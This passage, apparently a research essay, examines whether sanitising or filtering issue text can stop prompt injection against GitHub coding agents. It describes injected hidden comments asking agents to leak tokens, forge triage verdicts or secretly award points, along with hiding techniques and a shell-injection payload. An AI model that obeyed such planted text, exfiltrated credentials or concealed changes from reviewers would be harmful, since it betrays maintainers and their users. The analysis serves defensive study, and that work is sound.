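# Can input sanitisation or output filtering solve prompt injection for coding agents that act on issue text?

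## How issue text reaches a coding agent and what filtering would have to achieve

A coding agent is a language model with tools. It reads a description of a software problem, edits files, runs commands and proposes a code change, called a patch. On code-hosting sites such as GitHub, the description often comes from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed on the project's page. Usually any account can file an issue on a public project, so the agent may take its task from a stranger. The agent has to follow the issue, which describes the fault and the repair that users want, but it cannot assume that the author means well.

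Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that makes a model act against the people it works for. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) traces the weakness to the fact that instructions and data reach a language model in one stream of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Script injection, an older attack on automated jobs, needs characters that a command interpreter will run as code, and a programmer can strip or escape those characters. Prompt injection needs no special syntax, as *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out, because ordinary sentences can change what the model takes its task to be.

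Maintainers, the people who run a project, can try to filter the model's input or its output. Input sanitisation removes, rewrites or blocks text before the agent reads it. Output filtering checks the commands, messages or code the agent produces, and may block them.

Many projects now face this problem. On GitHub, agents often run inside a workflow, an automated job that starts on an event such as a new issue and runs with its own credentials. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These figures count files rather than running agents, and they include workflows that review code changes and never read an issue. Wang and colleagues separately collected 13,392 workflows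 from 10,792 repositories (a repository stores a project's code and its history) to search for weaknesses.

### An issue in five parts

The following issue is invented. An outsider files it on a public library that turns written dates into a form that programs can use.

1. The symptom: the library reads "1 March 2026, 09:00 JST", drops the abbreviation for Japan Standard Time, and returns a time that is nine hours off.
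2. A command that reproduces the fault, one line of Python that calls the parser on that date and prints the result.
3. The behaviour wanted: the parser should recognise common time-zone abbreviations and raise an error when it meets one it does not know.
4. A request to add a dependency, that is, a package by somebody else on which the library would then rely. The author names it, `tzshort`, and explains that it contains the table of abbreviations.
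5. A hidden comment, invisible on the web page, in which the author tells any AI agent to include its access token in its reply.

An agent needs parts 1 to 3. GitHub advises users of its coding agent that an ideal task includes a clear description of the problem, which a good bug report provides. Part 5 is an off-task injection because fixing a date parser never requires anyone's credentials.

Part 4 would be worded the same way whether `tzshort` is a harmless, useful table or a package the author uploaded last week with code that steals passwords during installation. In the second case, part 4 is a malicious specification, meaning a harmful change that the author requests as part of the fix itself, so an agent that obeys it appears to be doing its job.

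Real attackers have tried both approaches. Nakibly and Babo describe a July 2026 issue on Google's gemini-cli project that looked like an ordinary report about API keys with special characters. Its raw text also contained a comment addressed to the project's duplicate-finding agent, with instructions to encode the workflow's GitHub token and copy it to a place where a later step might print it. On a copy of a large documentation project, Microsoft (2026) found an issue whose author presented a harmful edit as a feature request for diagnostic telemetry. The bot that read it could open pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the project. Microsoft believes the author was using the copy to test which attacks work.

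### From the issue form to the patch

When the outsider submits the date issue, GitHub stores the raw text, written in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple formatting marks. A browser displays a rendered version without the HTML comments, but most agents receive the raw text. A maintainer who opens the page therefore sees parts 1 to 4, while the maintainer's agent gets all five.

Opening the issue also creates an event, and GitHub includes the title and body in the event's data. A workflow can then copy both into a prompt. Wang and colleagues show a simplified version of a labelling workflow from openai/codex, the repository of OpenAI's coding agent. In the prompt, the maintainers instruct the model to choose labels for the issue. The workflow pastes the title and body below that instruction, and the prompt ends with a request for an answer in JSON, a format that scripts can read. The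 workflow's settings let any user start the agent. If the date library ran the same workflow, the model would receive a single text with the maintainers' one-line instruction a few lines above a stranger's request for the token.

The model's answer then takes effect by one of two routes. In the route Wang and colleagues call Prompt-to-Agent, the injected text steers the agent's own tools, so that the agent runs a command, reads a file or posts a comment. In Prompt-to-Script, the model only returns text, and an ordinary script acts on it. The labelling workflow contains both routes. Its second job extracts the labels from the model's answer and applies each one with GitHub's command-line tool. Taking away the agent's tools would not close the Prompt-to-Script route, because the script has its own permissions and acts on the model's text without checking it. A bad label does little damage,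 but a script that pushed code this way would be much worse.

All this happens on a runner, a machine that GitHub starts for the job (some projects supply their own). Microsoft notes that, depending on the configuration, the runner may receive the repository's contents, a GitHub token, cloud credentials and keys for publishing packages. Microsoft found the same pattern across vendors: untrusted text from an event enters a prompt, the workflow acts on the model's output, and secrets and tools are available.

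The agent returns a label, a comment or a patch to the project. For the date issue, a patch would contain new parsing code, probably a test and, if the agent followed part 4, one extra line in the list of required packages. A comment could contain a request for more detail or, if the agent followed part 5, a working token posted on a public page.

### Four kinds of agent

Nakibly and Babo sort the agents on GitHub into four classes by what they read and what they can do. Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of each change.

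| Agent | What it reads | What it may do | With the date issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | New issues | Label, deduplicate, classify, prioritise | Labels it as a bug and looks for earlier reports |
| Review agent | Pull requests | Comment, and sometimes approve or request changes | Does nothing until somebody proposes a patch |
| CI agent | What the workflow passes to it | Run commands, often with tokens and secrets in reach | May run the command in part 2 |
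| Coding agent | Issues, pull requests, repository files | Edit files and implement the change | Repairs the parser and proposes a patch |

Agents described as doing triage can have very different powers. In GitHub's *IssueOps*, a guide to automating work on issues, the example triage agent has read-only permission and can produce at most two comments. Anthropic also publishes an example triage workflow, which Isbarov and colleagues included in their tests. Any user can start it, the agent's tools are unrestricted, and the step that fetches the code leaves a GitHub credential on the runner. Both would put a label or a comment on the date issue, but part 5 is far more serious for Anthropic's example than for GitHub's.

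One agent can also pass work to another. GitHub (2026) lists the actions for which a triage agent can attach its reasons, which include adding labels, closing issues and assigning the issue to an agent. Text read by a labelling agent with few permissions can then reach an agent that writes code.

### Automatic start or a maintainer's decision

In the more cautious arrangement, a person starts the agent. A maintainer opens the date issue, picks Copilot (GitHub's coding agent) from the list of assignees and can add instructions. GitHub gives the agent the issue's title, description and existing comments, but not later comments. Copilot then creates a branch, opens a draft pull request, adds commits as it works and asks for a review, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*.

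GitHub filters and limits this route in several ways. Only users with write access can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes HTML comments from the text, and a person must merge the result. If the outsider hid part 5 in an HTML comment, the agent never receives it. Part 4 still reaches the agent intact, in an issue that a maintainer has assigned. The maintainer may have checked the package, or may have recognised the bug from the symptom and assigned the issue without checking.

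When an agent starts automatically, nobody has read the issue beforehand. In June 2026 GitHub made it possible for a newly opened issue to start a Copilot run (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026), and since August a comment can start one too (GitHub, 2026). By default these automations ignore events from users without write access, though a project can choose to accept those events. According to the June version of GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, the feature is available only in private and internal repositories. On public projects, the exposed workflow is more likely to be one that maintainers built themselves from a vendor's action, a ready-made component. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions and found that only 21 have an explicit setting for who may start them. With the rest, whoever writes the workflow has to remember to add a check.

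Issue text can also reach an agent when a developer working in a code editor asks it about a particular issue, a case that GitHub considers in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. The developer is present, but a stranger's text still ends up in the prompt.

### Where a filter can stand

Input sanitisation happens between the stored issue and the prompt. A filter there can check the text's provenance (who wrote it and what standing that account has in the project) and drop everything from outsiders. It can delete anything a human reader would not see, which removes part 5 of the date issue in its present form. It can also search the visible text for instructions that look like an attack, or have another model rewrite the issue before the agent gets it. An older edition of the GitHub Next documentation describes a modest version where workflows receive a copy of the title and description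 with user mentions neutralised and web addresses filtered.

Output filters can work at several points after the model. One can inspect each command before it runs. Another can search outgoing comments for anything that resembles a credential. A third can restrict the model's answer to a fixed vocabulary before a script uses it; in the GitHub Next example, a triage agent can apply only five named labels. The last point is before a patch is merged into the main code, when GitHub scans Copilot's code for security flaws and leaked secrets and checks new dependencies against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities.

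Some output filters include human review. GitHub's settings for changes that agents make to issues range from holding every change for review to applying nearly all of them. By default, GitHub applies only the high-confidence changes.

An input filter has to predict from the issue text what the agent would do. An output filter can inspect a command to install `tzshort`, but the command is the same whether the package is safe or malicious, and whether the maintainers wanted it or only the stranger who wrote the issue did.

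There are two defences besides filtering. A vendor can train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, or a maintainer can tell it to. The project can also restrict what the agent can do, for instance by keeping secrets off the runner.

### What would count as solving the problem

Solving prompt injection here means that attacks fail even when the attacker knows the defence, and that the agent still does the work requested in legitimate issues. Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent could meet the first by never reading issues from outsiders, or the second by using no filter.

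It is realistic to assume that attackers know the defence on a public project. Microsoft points out that anyone can read the workflow file in the repository, and about one in five of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found name the target agent's real tools or output fields. Security researchers call an attack designed with such knowledge an adaptive attack. A filter that stops last year's examples meets this condition only if it also withstands serious attempts to bypass it.

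The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent performs the attacker's action. A rate of zero in a small test is weak evidence that an attack won't work. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and they calculate that five failures are still consistent with a true success rate as high as 43.4% (at 95% confidence). The attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 63% for *p* = 1% and *k* = 100. A hundred strange issues on one project would attract attention, so the formula overstates the danger there, but an attacker could spread them over a hundred projects.

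Two measures describe how a defence affects legitimate work. Utility is how much of that work the agent still completes with the defence in place, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that a filter wrongly blocks or alters. Even a small false positive rate matters because attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo's census found about one hidden attack in 3.3 million items, so a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate items would block about 33,000 of them for each attack. Isbarov and colleagues report both utility and attack success. Without defences, the agents in their test completed all five legitimate review tasks, but all nine attacks succeeded. With the full set of countermeasures, the agents completed three of the five tasks and none of the attacks succeeded.

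They also do not count human approval as a defence of an automatic service. If a maintainer withholds approval, the agent never runs, so every attack fails but the contributor gets nothing either. Once the maintainer approves the run, the agent is exposed again. Agents that are supposed to work on outsiders' issues can hardly shut out untrusted text altogether. GitHub accepts in *Under the hood* (2026), its account of the security design of its agentic workflows, that agents "must consume untrusted inputs".

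For the date issue, a solution would let the agent read the symptom, run the legitimate command and build the behaviour the author wants. It would keep the token out of the reply however the attacker rewords or hides part 5. It would also allow `tzshort` when the package is legitimate and block it when it is not, even though the request is worded the same in both cases.

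## Why the same sentence can be a specification or an attack

When a maintainer assigns the date issue to an agent and writes "fix this issue", the instructions for what the parser should do come from the issue's author. The parser should recognise common time-zone abbreviations and raise an error for unknown ones. The maintainer has given a stranger authority over part of what the agent builds for this task, usually without saying how far that authority extends.

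If the agent treats the whole issue as information and obeys none of it, it learns that the parser drops "JST". For a plain bug like that, it might guess the repair from the symptom, but it would have to leave out the error for unknown abbreviations, which only the stranger asked for. A feature request contains only the instruction, so the agent would have nothing to guess from. If the agent instead obeys everything it reads, it adds `tzshort` and posts the access token.

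A sensible contractor would follow the author's wishes as far as they serve the job. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) places a similar limit on trusted sources in general, whose authority remains bounded by the user's task and the system's policy. This limit deals with the token, but it helps much less with `tzshort`, because the issue's author also describes the job.

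Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is content to report if the user asked the agent for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. The sender also matters, since a request for details of a stock market flotation may be routine from a colleague and an attack from someone else. Chang and colleagues therefore classify an injected instruction only together with the user's task and the surrounding system, so the same words can get different labels in different systems.

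Like a summariser, a triage agent on GitHub can label an issue without following any of the requests in it, so a maintainer could tell it to treat them all as content rather than instructions. A coding agent has to act on some of those requests. A strict filter therefore interferes much less with labelling than with repair, even when both agents read the same issue.

Whether a sentence is an attack can also depend on who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo point out that a project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. They therefore define an attack by its victim. Their classifier had only the title, the hidden text and a little context, and it labelled 1,019 items as attacks. Manual review showed that 101 of these were projects' messages to their own agents, written in commanding language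 that looked like an attack.

### Requests outside the task and requests inside it

Most of the hidden attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census are off-task injections. In 19 of the 43 attacks on issues and pull requests, the attacker wanted the agent's secrets. Another 11 came from one account, which planted the same bait issue in its own repositories. It required an agent to star all of the account's repositories, follow the account and fork the project before fixing anything. No bug fix needs these steps, so someone who knew the task and the text could recognise the request as foreign without knowing anything about the author.

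Eight attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict. In one, on Microsoft's agent-framework project, the attacker used a fake note to claim that the issue had already passed review and to order the triage agent to return `allow_triage=true`. An honest reporter has no reason to write such a note, so an input filter could look for one. An output filter has much less to look for, because the agent should return the same value for every acceptable issue.

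The clearest malicious specification in the census comes from Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Its owner lets users propose features, which the bot files as GitHub issues for a coding agent to implement. In September 2026, issue 21 relayed a user's request for a new command. In hidden text, the user also asked to receive a million points whenever anyone used the command. The user told the agent not to mention this during review because "it's a surprise", and said it could disguise their name with base64, a common way to encode data as plain characters.

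Nakibly and Babo note that the attack works without an exploit, as long as the agent treats a user's request as a specification. The owner set up the agent to do that. Awarding points is normal for a game bot, and "when somebody uses this command, award points" could be the first line of an honest proposal. If the agent complied, it would write valid code that did what the issue described.

The hidden text, the secrecy and the disguised name reveal this requester's intent. A more careful attacker would drop all three. The request might then openly describe a "founder's bonus" for a short list of players that includes the attacker, and the owner might like the idea. Whether it is an attack depends on what the owner wants and whether the listed players deserve a bonus, and neither can be determined from the issue. The GitHub account that filed it doesn't identify the requester, since every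 proposal arrives through the same bot.

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five models. One small model fully or partly carried out eight, but not the Kings_Herald request. This is weak evidence that coding agents would refuse that request. Each model gave only one response, with simulated tools, so the test covered only the first step of a longer attack. An agent building a new command would normally read the existing code first and write the reward later. The census also excludes anything written in plain view, so it would have missed the "founder's bonus" version.

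Some requests are hard to place in either group. A bug report about API keys might ask the agent to reproduce the fault with whatever key is available. The request is on topic, and a developer might well do this on a private machine with a test key, but on a public runner the output could expose a real key. Chang and colleagues separate on-topic from off-topic injections, but an on-topic request may still be unnecessary for any repair. To decide, the agent has to know whether a dummy key would reproduce the fault equally well, and that depends on the software.

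An attacker can also divide a harmful request into parts that look ordinary. In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asks a coding agent to investigate a software issue. The agent reads a web page with instructions to start a local server for its workspace files and then visit a second page. The second page has instructions to open that server to the internet and send the address to the attacker. Developers often start local servers, so a filter that checks each page separately could classify the first one as harmless, even though the two sets of instructions are dangerous together.

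### Why the cure for SQL and shell injection does not carry over

Programmers have dealt with a similar confusion in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up issues by author by pasting the name a visitor types into a query, such as `SELECT * FROM issues WHERE author = 'anna'`. A visitor who types `anna' OR 'a' = 'a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every issue.

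With a parameterised query, the programmer writes `WHERE author = ?` and sends the name separately. The database interprets the query before the name is filled in, so it can only treat the name as a value. The same visitor's input now produces a search for an author with that exact name. The programmer doesn't need to list dangerous names or guess the visitor's intentions.

Shell injection works the same way. A workflow might print an issue's title with the line `echo "New issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"`. GitHub inserts the title before the shell, the program that runs commands, reads the line. If the title is `"; env; echo "`, the line becomes three commands, and the second prints the runner's environment variables, which often include secrets. An advisory on the security site Openwall (2026) recommends moving such text into environment variables and validating it before use. If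 the workflow stores the title in a variable and runs `echo "New issue: $TITLE"` instead, the shell determines where the command ends before it substitutes the title, so it prints the whole title as text and doesn't run `env`.

Attackers tried to exploit this old weakness on a large scale on 1 September 2026, according to *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026), which summarises The Register's report on research by the security company Radware. They posted 77 malicious issues, pull requests and comments within 43 minutes, and six more in the next two minutes. The posts went to 61 public repositories from 74 accounts. Many of the accounts had a genuine development history, so the researchers suspected that those accounts had been hijacked. Each post had a shell command inside an HTML comment, meant to collect environment variables and send them to the attackers'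 server.

These commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code. Radware found evidence of this in two cases but could not say whether the attacker went on to change any software. Because no AI agent had to be involved, Nakibly and Babo removed 30 payloads of this type from their census, although a hidden shell command and a hidden instruction to an agent would look alike to a maintainer.

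Script injection has a complete fix, but not everyone uses it. Datadog Security Labs reported in 2026 that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow that was open to script injection or had a dangerous trigger, a figure that combines two kinds of fault. A maintainer who learns of the problem can fix it by rewriting the line, but the text that an agent reads has no equivalent line to rewrite. A workflow can pass the date issue safely through an environment variable, and the agent will still read part 5.

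In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C notes that a database handles a query and a value differently, whereas a model only ever predicts the next token. Developers can mark some passages as data or train the model to prioritise instructions, but in his view this adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. He thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fix SQL injection.

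A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges can get to use its greater privileges on their behalf. Security engineers can normally fix such a program, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, since they cannot rule them out. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request.

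Coding agents face a further difficulty that better models would not remove. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and an applicant hides an order to approve the application. The recruiter never wants applicants to give orders, so a model that kept instructions and data perfectly apart would solve the problem. It would not solve the problem for a maintainer, who wants a stranger's description to determine what the code does and so has to let some of the stranger's wishes across any boundary between data and instructions.

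The nearest equivalent in databases is a public service that lets visitors write their own queries. Parameterised queries don't help there, because the visitor is supposed to supply the query. The operator instead gives visitors a database account that cannot read or change anything important. The same problem arises when untrusted text has to direct an agent's actions, and much of the solution is to limit what the agent can do.

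### How well any filter can separate attacks from honest requests

If no grammar separates an attack from a specification, a filter has to go by likelihood, that is, by whether the text looks more like something an attacker would write. A standard result in statistical testing limits how well this can work.

Take one type of request, such as a request to add a dependency. Let *H*(*x*) be the share of honest requests that have the exact text *x*, and let *A*(*x*) be the share of malicious requests with that text. A filter blocks text *x* with probability *f*(*x*), which lies between 0 (always let it through) and 1 (always block it). The detection rate is the sum of *A*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all possible texts, and the false positive rate is the sum of *H*(*x*)*f*(*x*). Subtracting one from the other gives:

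detection rate − false positive rate = sum over all *x* of [*A*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*)

This difference is largest when the filter blocks every text that is more common among attackers than among honest authors, and lets everything else through. The sum is then *A*(*x*) − *H*(*x*) added up over the texts where *A*(*x*) is larger, which is called the total variation distance between the two groups of texts. It is 0 if attackers and honest authors write each text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same thing. Detection rate minus false positive rate can therefore never exceed this distance.

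A filter that decides from the text alone cannot tell a specification from an attack when the same sentence could be either. This is true whether the filter is a list of phrases, a trained classifier, a large language model or a person. It is also true of a filter that deletes suspicious requests and keeps the rest of the issue, because it still has to decide which requests to delete.

Suppose 60% of malicious dependency requests name a package published within the last month, and 40% of honest ones do too, because people like to recommend their new work. Suppose also that the text contains the publication date and the requests are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.2. A filter that blocks every request for a new package catches 60% of the attacks and blocks 40% of the honest requests, and no filter can catch that many attacks while blocking fewer honest requests. To catch 80%, the filter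 would also have to block half of the requests for older packages, raising its false positive rate to 70%. The general limit allows a rate as low as 60%, but a filter may not reach that limit at every setting.

The lowest possible cost at several distances is as follows.

| Distance between attack and honest text | Honest requests blocked to catch 60% of attacks | Honest requests blocked to catch 95% of attacks | Attacks caught if the filter may block 1% of honest requests |
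|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at least 55% | at least 90% | at most 6% |
| 0.2 | at least 40% | at least 75% | at most 21% |
| 0.5 | at least 10% | at least 45% | at most 51% |
| 0.9 | possibly none | at least 5% | at most 91% |

A block is also weak evidence of an attack when the distance is small. In the example, the filter blocks 60% of malicious requests and 40% of legitimate ones, so if attacks are rare, a blocked request is only about 1.5 times as likely to be malicious as a request picked at random. If one dependency request in a thousand is malicious, about 1.5 in a thousand blocked requests are. A maintainer who reviewed blocked requests by hand would find so few attacks that they would soon stop expecting any.

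These distances are assumptions. Measuring a real one would require a large collection of malicious specifications, including those that nobody noticed. An attacker can also make the distance smaller. The simplest way is to copy an honest request for a dependency, including its reasons and polite tone, and change the package name. If honest authors recommend unfamiliar packages in the same words, the distance approaches zero and the filter does no better than blocking at random.

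The limit barely constrains filtering for part 5 of the date issue. An attacker who wants the token has to convey that to the agent somehow, and honest reporters almost never ask an agent to publish its credentials. The two groups of texts therefore hardly overlap, so the distance is close to 1 and a filter could in theory catch nearly every attack while blocking almost nothing else. Such a filter may still be hard to build, because the attacker can rephrase, translate or encode the request. Better design or more training could help a filter catch these variants, but neither would help against an attack that perfectly imitates a specification.

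The Kings_Herald request, as written, is relatively easy to filter because it asks the programmer to hide a reward from the reviewer. Few honest users ask for that, so a filter could block secrecy clauses and reject few legitimate requests. Blocking every request for a bonus would reject many legitimate ones, because the game's users enjoy proposing bonuses.

### What changes when the filter knows more than the text

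Giving a filter more information cannot reduce the distance, since the filter can be designed to ignore it. The most obvious information to add is the request's author. Suppose that half of all honest dependency requests come from project members and every malicious one comes from an outsider. A rule that blocks all requests from outsiders catches every attack and blocks half of the honest requests. The difference between the two blocking rates is now 0.5, compared with at most 0.2 using the text alone.

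But the burden falls entirely on honest outsiders, the people a public issue form is for. If their requests resemble attackers' requests as closely as before, the distance between the two is still 0.2, and a maintainer who wants to accept some outsiders' requests faces the original problem again. An author check also fails when an attacker uses a member's account. In Kings_Herald, the check would need the Discord user's identity, because the GitHub account belongs to the bot.

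For `tzshort`, the maintainer can learn more from the package than from the issue. If the package's installation script reads password files, a malicious request is easy to tell from an honest one with identical wording. Checking the package can therefore catch an attack that no check of the issue could. It will still miss an attacker who publishes a harmless table of abbreviations and plans to add harmful code in a later version, once the library depends on it, because only the attacker knows the plan when the request is made.

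The same reasoning applies to output filters, which check patches instead of issue texts. If two issues have the same text and the agent consults nothing else that differs between them, it will produce the same range of patches for both, so an output filter has no more information for telling them apart than an input filter. It has more when the agent has brought in something new, for instance by downloading the package. Harm may also be easier to see in a patch, because an obscure sentence in an issue can become an obvious line of code. A reviewer who skipped the sentence may notice code that gives one player a million points.

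### Differences that a filter cannot compute

The distance measures how much information the text contains. A filter also has to extract that information in a reasonable time, which may be impossible even when no attack has the same wording as an honest request.

Someone with the key to two encrypted messages can see that one is a greeting and the other a request for a password, but to anyone else both look like random characters. An outsider could in principle try every key, but with good encryption this would take too long to be practical. If a model could decode such messages and its filter could not, the filter could not reliably tell which one to block.

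*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball and colleagues, presents a formal result of this kind. It concerns a language model with separate filters that check prompts and answers for harmful content. The filters have only black-box access to the model, so they can observe its inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. Ball and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, both prompt filtering and answer filtering face significant computational barriers. These assumptions say that certain problems are too hard for any feasible computation. They are unproven, but much of modern encryption depends on them.

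Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make an intelligent model safe by leaving judgment to an outside filter. This is a reason not to look for a filter with a general guarantee, particularly one much weaker than the model it protects. Chang and colleagues describe a mild practical version of the problem, in which an agent may understand a language or encoding that a small detector does not. They add that an attacker cannot count on this to get through, because a filter can reject text simply for looking suspicious.

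The result does not give a failure rate for ordinary filters on ordinary issues. A filter may stop nearly all the attacks that people send and still have no guarantee against the worst possible one. The barriers apply to filters with only black-box access to the model, so the result leaves open what a filter could do by examining the model's internals. A maintainer could also refuse any text that the filter cannot read, but on a software project this could block legitimate bug reports, which are full of hashes, encoded data and long error logs.

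For the date issue, the result matters most to part 5, where an attacker may have to disguise a request that would otherwise stand out. Part 4 doesn't need cryptography, because a filter can correctly parse its plain-English recommendation of `tzshort` and still be unable to determine whether the package is safe.

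## Removing text that human readers cannot see

A sanitiser can remove whatever a person looking at the issue page would not see, without judging what any sentence means. Someone filing an honest bug report rarely needs to tell the agent something that the maintainer can't read. This rule catches part 5 of the date issue, but real bug reports make it harder to program than it sounds.

### Ways to hide text in an issue

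The easiest way to hide text in an issue is to put it in an HTML comment (`<!-- ... -->`). Projects use comments in their issue templates for guidance, such as "give your version number here", which is hidden once someone files the issue. So many issues contain these comments that an attacker's comment doesn't look odd even in the raw text. Microsoft saw attackers use this method in public repositories.

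Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, offers several other ways to hide text. Its "tag" characters match the ordinary English alphabet but have no visible shape. The letter A is U+0041 and its invisible counterpart is U+E0041, so an attacker can hide a whole sentence by shifting every letter's number by the same amount. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen, and two of them can stand for 0 and 1 to encode a message. Other characters reverse the direction of the text, so that a person sees the letters in a different order from the one the agent receives.

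An author can also hide text by giving it the same colour as the page. GitHub displays mathematical formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and a formula can contain white text. This text is invisible on a white page, but a reader using GitHub's dark theme would probably notice it. Web styling can also hide text by shrinking it to nothing or switching off its display. GitHub removes such styling, so the text stays visible there, but it is hidden on package registries and in code editors that display the same file with the styling intact.

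Demonstrations of these attacks often use invisible Unicode, but Nakibly and Babo found it rare in practice. They searched the README files (a project's front page) of the two million most popular repositories for all of these methods and found hidden text aimed at AI agents in 107 repositories. Of these, 105 used HTML comments, one used web styling, one used invisible Unicode and none used white formulas. Maintainers write READMEs, so this is only indirect evidence of what a hostile stranger would put in an issue.

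### Stripping hidden text without damaging the bug report

Suppose the date library's maintainers write a sanitiser that deletes everything between the two comment marks in the raw text. It removes part 5. Somebody then reports that the parser crashes on dates copied from a certain web page and pastes the page's source into a code block, the Markdown format for text that GitHub should display exactly as typed. GitHub shows any HTML comment inside the block, marks included. If a comment causes the crash, the sanitiser would delete it and the agent would try to reproduce the crash without it.

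The sanitiser therefore has to identify which parts of the issue are code before it deletes any comments. It also has to place the start and end of each code block exactly where GitHub does. Otherwise it might mistake text that the browser hides for displayed code and keep it.

A similar mistake affected GitHub's MCP server, a program through which AI tools fetch issues. Blackwell, a developer who proposed a fix, explains that the server's sanitiser treated angle brackets as HTML tags even inside code, so an agent that fetched an issue containing `mut_raw_ptr<int>` received only `mut_raw_ptr`. If the issue reported a bug about types, the missing `<int>` could be the most important detail. The fix replaces the brackets inside code with placeholders, cleans the rest of the text and then puts the brackets back. A reviewer found that exempting code in this way could weaken the filter, and Blackwell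 added a further check.

Invisible characters need different treatment, because they remain invisible inside a code block. An attacker could put tag characters in the middle of a pasted error log, and a sanitiser that skipped all code would let them through. But deleting them everywhere can hide bugs. Suppose the date in part 2 came from a web page and has a zero-width space before "JST", which is why the parser drops the abbreviation. Once the sanitiser deletes the space, the command works and the agent reports that it can't find a bug. It would be safer to replace the character with a visible label such as `[U+200B]`, so that both the agent and the maintainer can see what was there.

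Some invisible characters are part of normal writing. Nakibly and Babo decoded all 1,797 stretches of invisible Unicode in their READMEs by hand, and almost all were legitimate. These included emoji and flags, which use invisible characters to select a picture, and the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian spelling needs to keep certain letters apart. A date library with Persian users would receive bug reports whose dates contain this character.

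For its agentic workflows, GitHub changes some markup instead of deleting it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists a step that replaces the angle brackets in HTML tags with round ones, so `<script>` becomes `(script)` and the agent can still see that a tag was there. If this step ran inside code, it would change `List<int>` to `List(int)`, which means something else in many programming languages. Other steps convert lookalike characters to their ordinary forms, remove the control codes that can manipulate a terminal, and cut off text beyond half a megabyte or 65,000 lines.

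The line between hidden and visible text can also be unclear. Bug reporters often put a long log in a collapsed section that opens with a click, and few maintainers read all of it. Removing collapsed sections would lose evidence the agent needs, but keeping them lets an attacker put instructions where nobody is likely to look.

### How people use hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo wanted to measure how often people hide text for AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments. They collected all of the roughly 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. They then added about 47.6 million items, including comments, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, for a total of about 142.7 million. The oldest GH Archive items dated from August 2025.

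Nakibly and Babo's program looked for HTML comments, skipping code blocks and the routine markers that bots leave. It found hidden text in 4.9 million items, or 3.4%. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 7,890 of those, all the hidden text came from the project's template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request as if the person filing it had written it. Because the models made many mistakes, Nakibly and Babo reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

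| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues | Pull requests | Comments and reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating or instructing the project's own agents | 511 | 287 | 721 | 1,519 |
| Steering what an AI writes, such as a reviewer's language | 89 | 260 | 25 | 374 |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 14 | 309 | 22 | 345 |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 39 | 4 | 0 | 43 |
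| All findings | 653 | 860 | 768 | 2,281 |

Almost all of the attacks are in issues, where an outsider can most easily reach a project's agent. In 24 of the 43 attacks, the attacker addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and in 17 of those it was a triage agent. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of these 43 attacks still had their hidden text online, and only one of the attacked projects had deleted the item. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text. If a maintainer closes an odd report without seeing the hidden comment, an agent that later searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.

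The census gives a lower bound on prompt injection on GitHub. It leaves out attacks in visible text, attacks hidden by other methods, and any attack that the two language models wrongly discarded. GH Archive is also incomplete. In August 2026 it recorded only about 2% as many issues as Nakibly and Babo's own collection. Because the census leaves out visible text, it can't show whether attackers prefer hidden text to visible text.

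### Replaying the attacks with the comments removed

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Each model played the kind of agent that the attacker had targeted, and could call simulated tools to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment. Each model received every attack twice, once as raw Markdown and once with HTML comments removed, for a total of 430 runs.

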